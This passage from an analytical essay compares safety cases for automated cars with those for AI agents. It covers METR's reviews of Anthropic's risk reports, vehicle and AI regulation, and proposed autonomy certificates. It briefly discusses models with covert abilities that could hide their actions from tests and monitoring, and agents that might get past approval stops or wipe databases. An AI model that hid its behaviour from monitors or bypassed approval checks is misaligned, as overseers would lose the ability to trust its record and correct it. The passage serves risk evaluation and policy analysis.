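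METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In a separate review of the sabotage risk, METR (2026) again accepted Anthropic's rating but found several supporting claims weak. It said weeks of public use without a major incident had increased its confidence.

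This outside evidence was reasonable to use, but like a taxi's crash record, it is available only after release, so it cannot justify the original decision to release the model.

The review also shows how quickly an inability argument can become outdated. METR received Anthropic's supporting material on March 6 and published its review on May 8. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excluded. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had assessed that model separately on April 7.

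### The August report and outside access

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models, those that act in ways their developers would reject, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before about a new internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Anthropic thus had less evidence for an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it can't do serious harm, as its models were becoming more capable.

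Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the structure of the new argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into three groups: known problems, unknown problems that appear across many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. The total risk is

R = Σ (p × h × u)

- p is the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs.
- h is the harm it would be expected to cause.
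- u is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.
- Σ means adding the results for the three groups.

This resembles the risk formula for cars, with u in place of 1 − C. A taxi company can estimate many of its factors by counting events, but Anthropic cannot count misalignment it has not found. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone knows how to calculate its terms.

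Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If they can hide what they are doing, good test results and clean monitoring logs become much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's arguments against eight specific routes to disaster do not rule out routes it failed to list.

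The rating also depends on which failures it covers. Anthropic's February account of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August account of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and careless code. An agent that guessed wrongly and wiped a database could therefore do great damage that wouldn't count towards this rating.

Reviewers have become more independent since February. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report, although the review was published without redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*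 notes that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access still depends on company policy. A developer could therefore withdraw it from a reviewer it disliked.

### What the law requires

European rules require manufacturers to show that an automated car is safe enough before selling it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Nolte and colleagues compare the main European and international rules.

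| Rule | Systems covered | Standard for acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Level 4 | The same comparison, with criteria specific to the operational design domain |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Levels 3 to 5 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |

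All three accept that some risk will remain. They also set a stricter standard than the one in Waymo's published comparisons. Without mileage figures for careful drivers, a manufacturer can't use crash statistics alone to show that it meets this standard. It also needs arguments about how a careful driver would behave in particular situations.

The British Act leaves the details to later regulations, which the government had not issued when Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in early 2025. It treats legality as a matter of degree too, requiring an "acceptably low risk" of traffic offences. Under the Act, making false or misleading statements about a vehicle's safety can be a crime. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also drawn up global rules for automated driving systems. These rules combine a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests and monitoring on the road.

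One provision of German law appears to demand zero risk, because it requires the authorities to withdraw a vehicle's permit if they "cannot rule out" danger to people. Nolte and colleagues observe that, taken literally, this would ban every automated car. Other provisions require the car to be as safe as human drivers, or safer, so a manufacturer could satisfy one part of the law while appearing to break another.

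The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk from general-purpose AI as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with these capabilities must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

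This definition has a problem similar to that of the definition in ISO 26262, under which a taxi that works as designed poses no hazard. Under the AI Act, a weaker model poses no systemic risk by definition, even if a careless company gives it access to something vital. Other laws may cover the resulting harm, but the Act's systemic-risk duties would not.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, also covers a model's tendencies and access. But it requires developers to define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, while using tendencies is optional. Developers must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation, which comes close to requiring a safety case with its defeaters.

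The code sets no common benchmark for acceptable risk comparable to the careful human driver. Each developer proposes its own criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally risky models.

### Autonomy certificates

To give outsiders a simpler signal, Feng and colleagues propose a certificate stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue it.

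To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case". This resembles a safety case, but its top claim is that the agent will behave at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run private tests to check the claim, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

For example, the developer of a database agent might seek a Level 3 certificate by showing that the agent always consults its user about important choices. This could form part of the safeguards argument in a safety case. If the developer later added a tool that could delete backups, the certificate would no longer be valid and the developer would have to reapply. Smaller changes might need only a quick review.

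The certificate would show how independently the agent acts, but not how much harm it could do. A Level 3 agent whose user approves everything may be more dangerous than a Level 5 agent confined to a copy of the database. Users can also change an agent's settings, as many of Claude Code's users do when they switch off permission requests. A useful certificate would have to cover the most autonomous setting users can select, or the developer would have to stop users from exceeding the certified level.

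Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, but an autonomy case has to establish the most an agent will do without help. If the product is meant to stop for approval, the certifier should therefore test both whether the agent can work without those stops and whether it can get past them.

### What transfers between cars and agents

The basic form of a safety case works for both kinds of system. A coding agent's developer can state the intended use, connect each claim to evidence, look for reasons the argument might fail, and keep checking after release. The car industry's distinction between the product and the company is also useful, because no test of the model would have revealed Anthropic's missing biology filters, which were a failure of the company's procedures.

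The distinction between global and scenario limits also applies to agents. A company could set one limit on how often its agent destroys data overall and another on how often it does so when a repair tool fails. An agent with a good overall record might still be reckless in that situation.

The car industry's estimates of failure rates transfer less well to agents. A brake sensor's past failures are a fair guide to its future ones if its design and conditions stay the same, but an agent's behaviour can change when someone rewrites its instructions. Attackers also search for the rare request that makes an agent fail, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that it will withstand them. Car engineers deal with deliberate attacks under a separate standard, ISO 21434, whereas an agent that reads messages from strangers faces them in ordinary use.

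The biggest gap is that digital agents have no agreed equivalent of miles driven. A mile is an imperfect measure because some roads are more dangerous than others, but companies and regulators can count miles for both software and human drivers. For agents, a developer might count actions, tasks or hours of work, and the choice can change which system looks safer.

Suppose two agents each wipe one live database in a year. The first takes 10 million actions to complete 10,000 tasks, and the second takes 1 million actions to complete 50,000 tasks. The first looks ten times safer per action, but the second looks five times safer per task. Neither rate reflects how much data the databases held, or whether anyone could restore it.

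There is also no good human benchmark. Police and insurers record many car crashes, but there is no comparable public record of how often database administrators delete live data by mistake. A company could collect this information about its own staff and compare its agent with them on the same tasks. That would help it decide whether to use the agent, but a regulator could not compare the result with another company's unless both had counted the same things.
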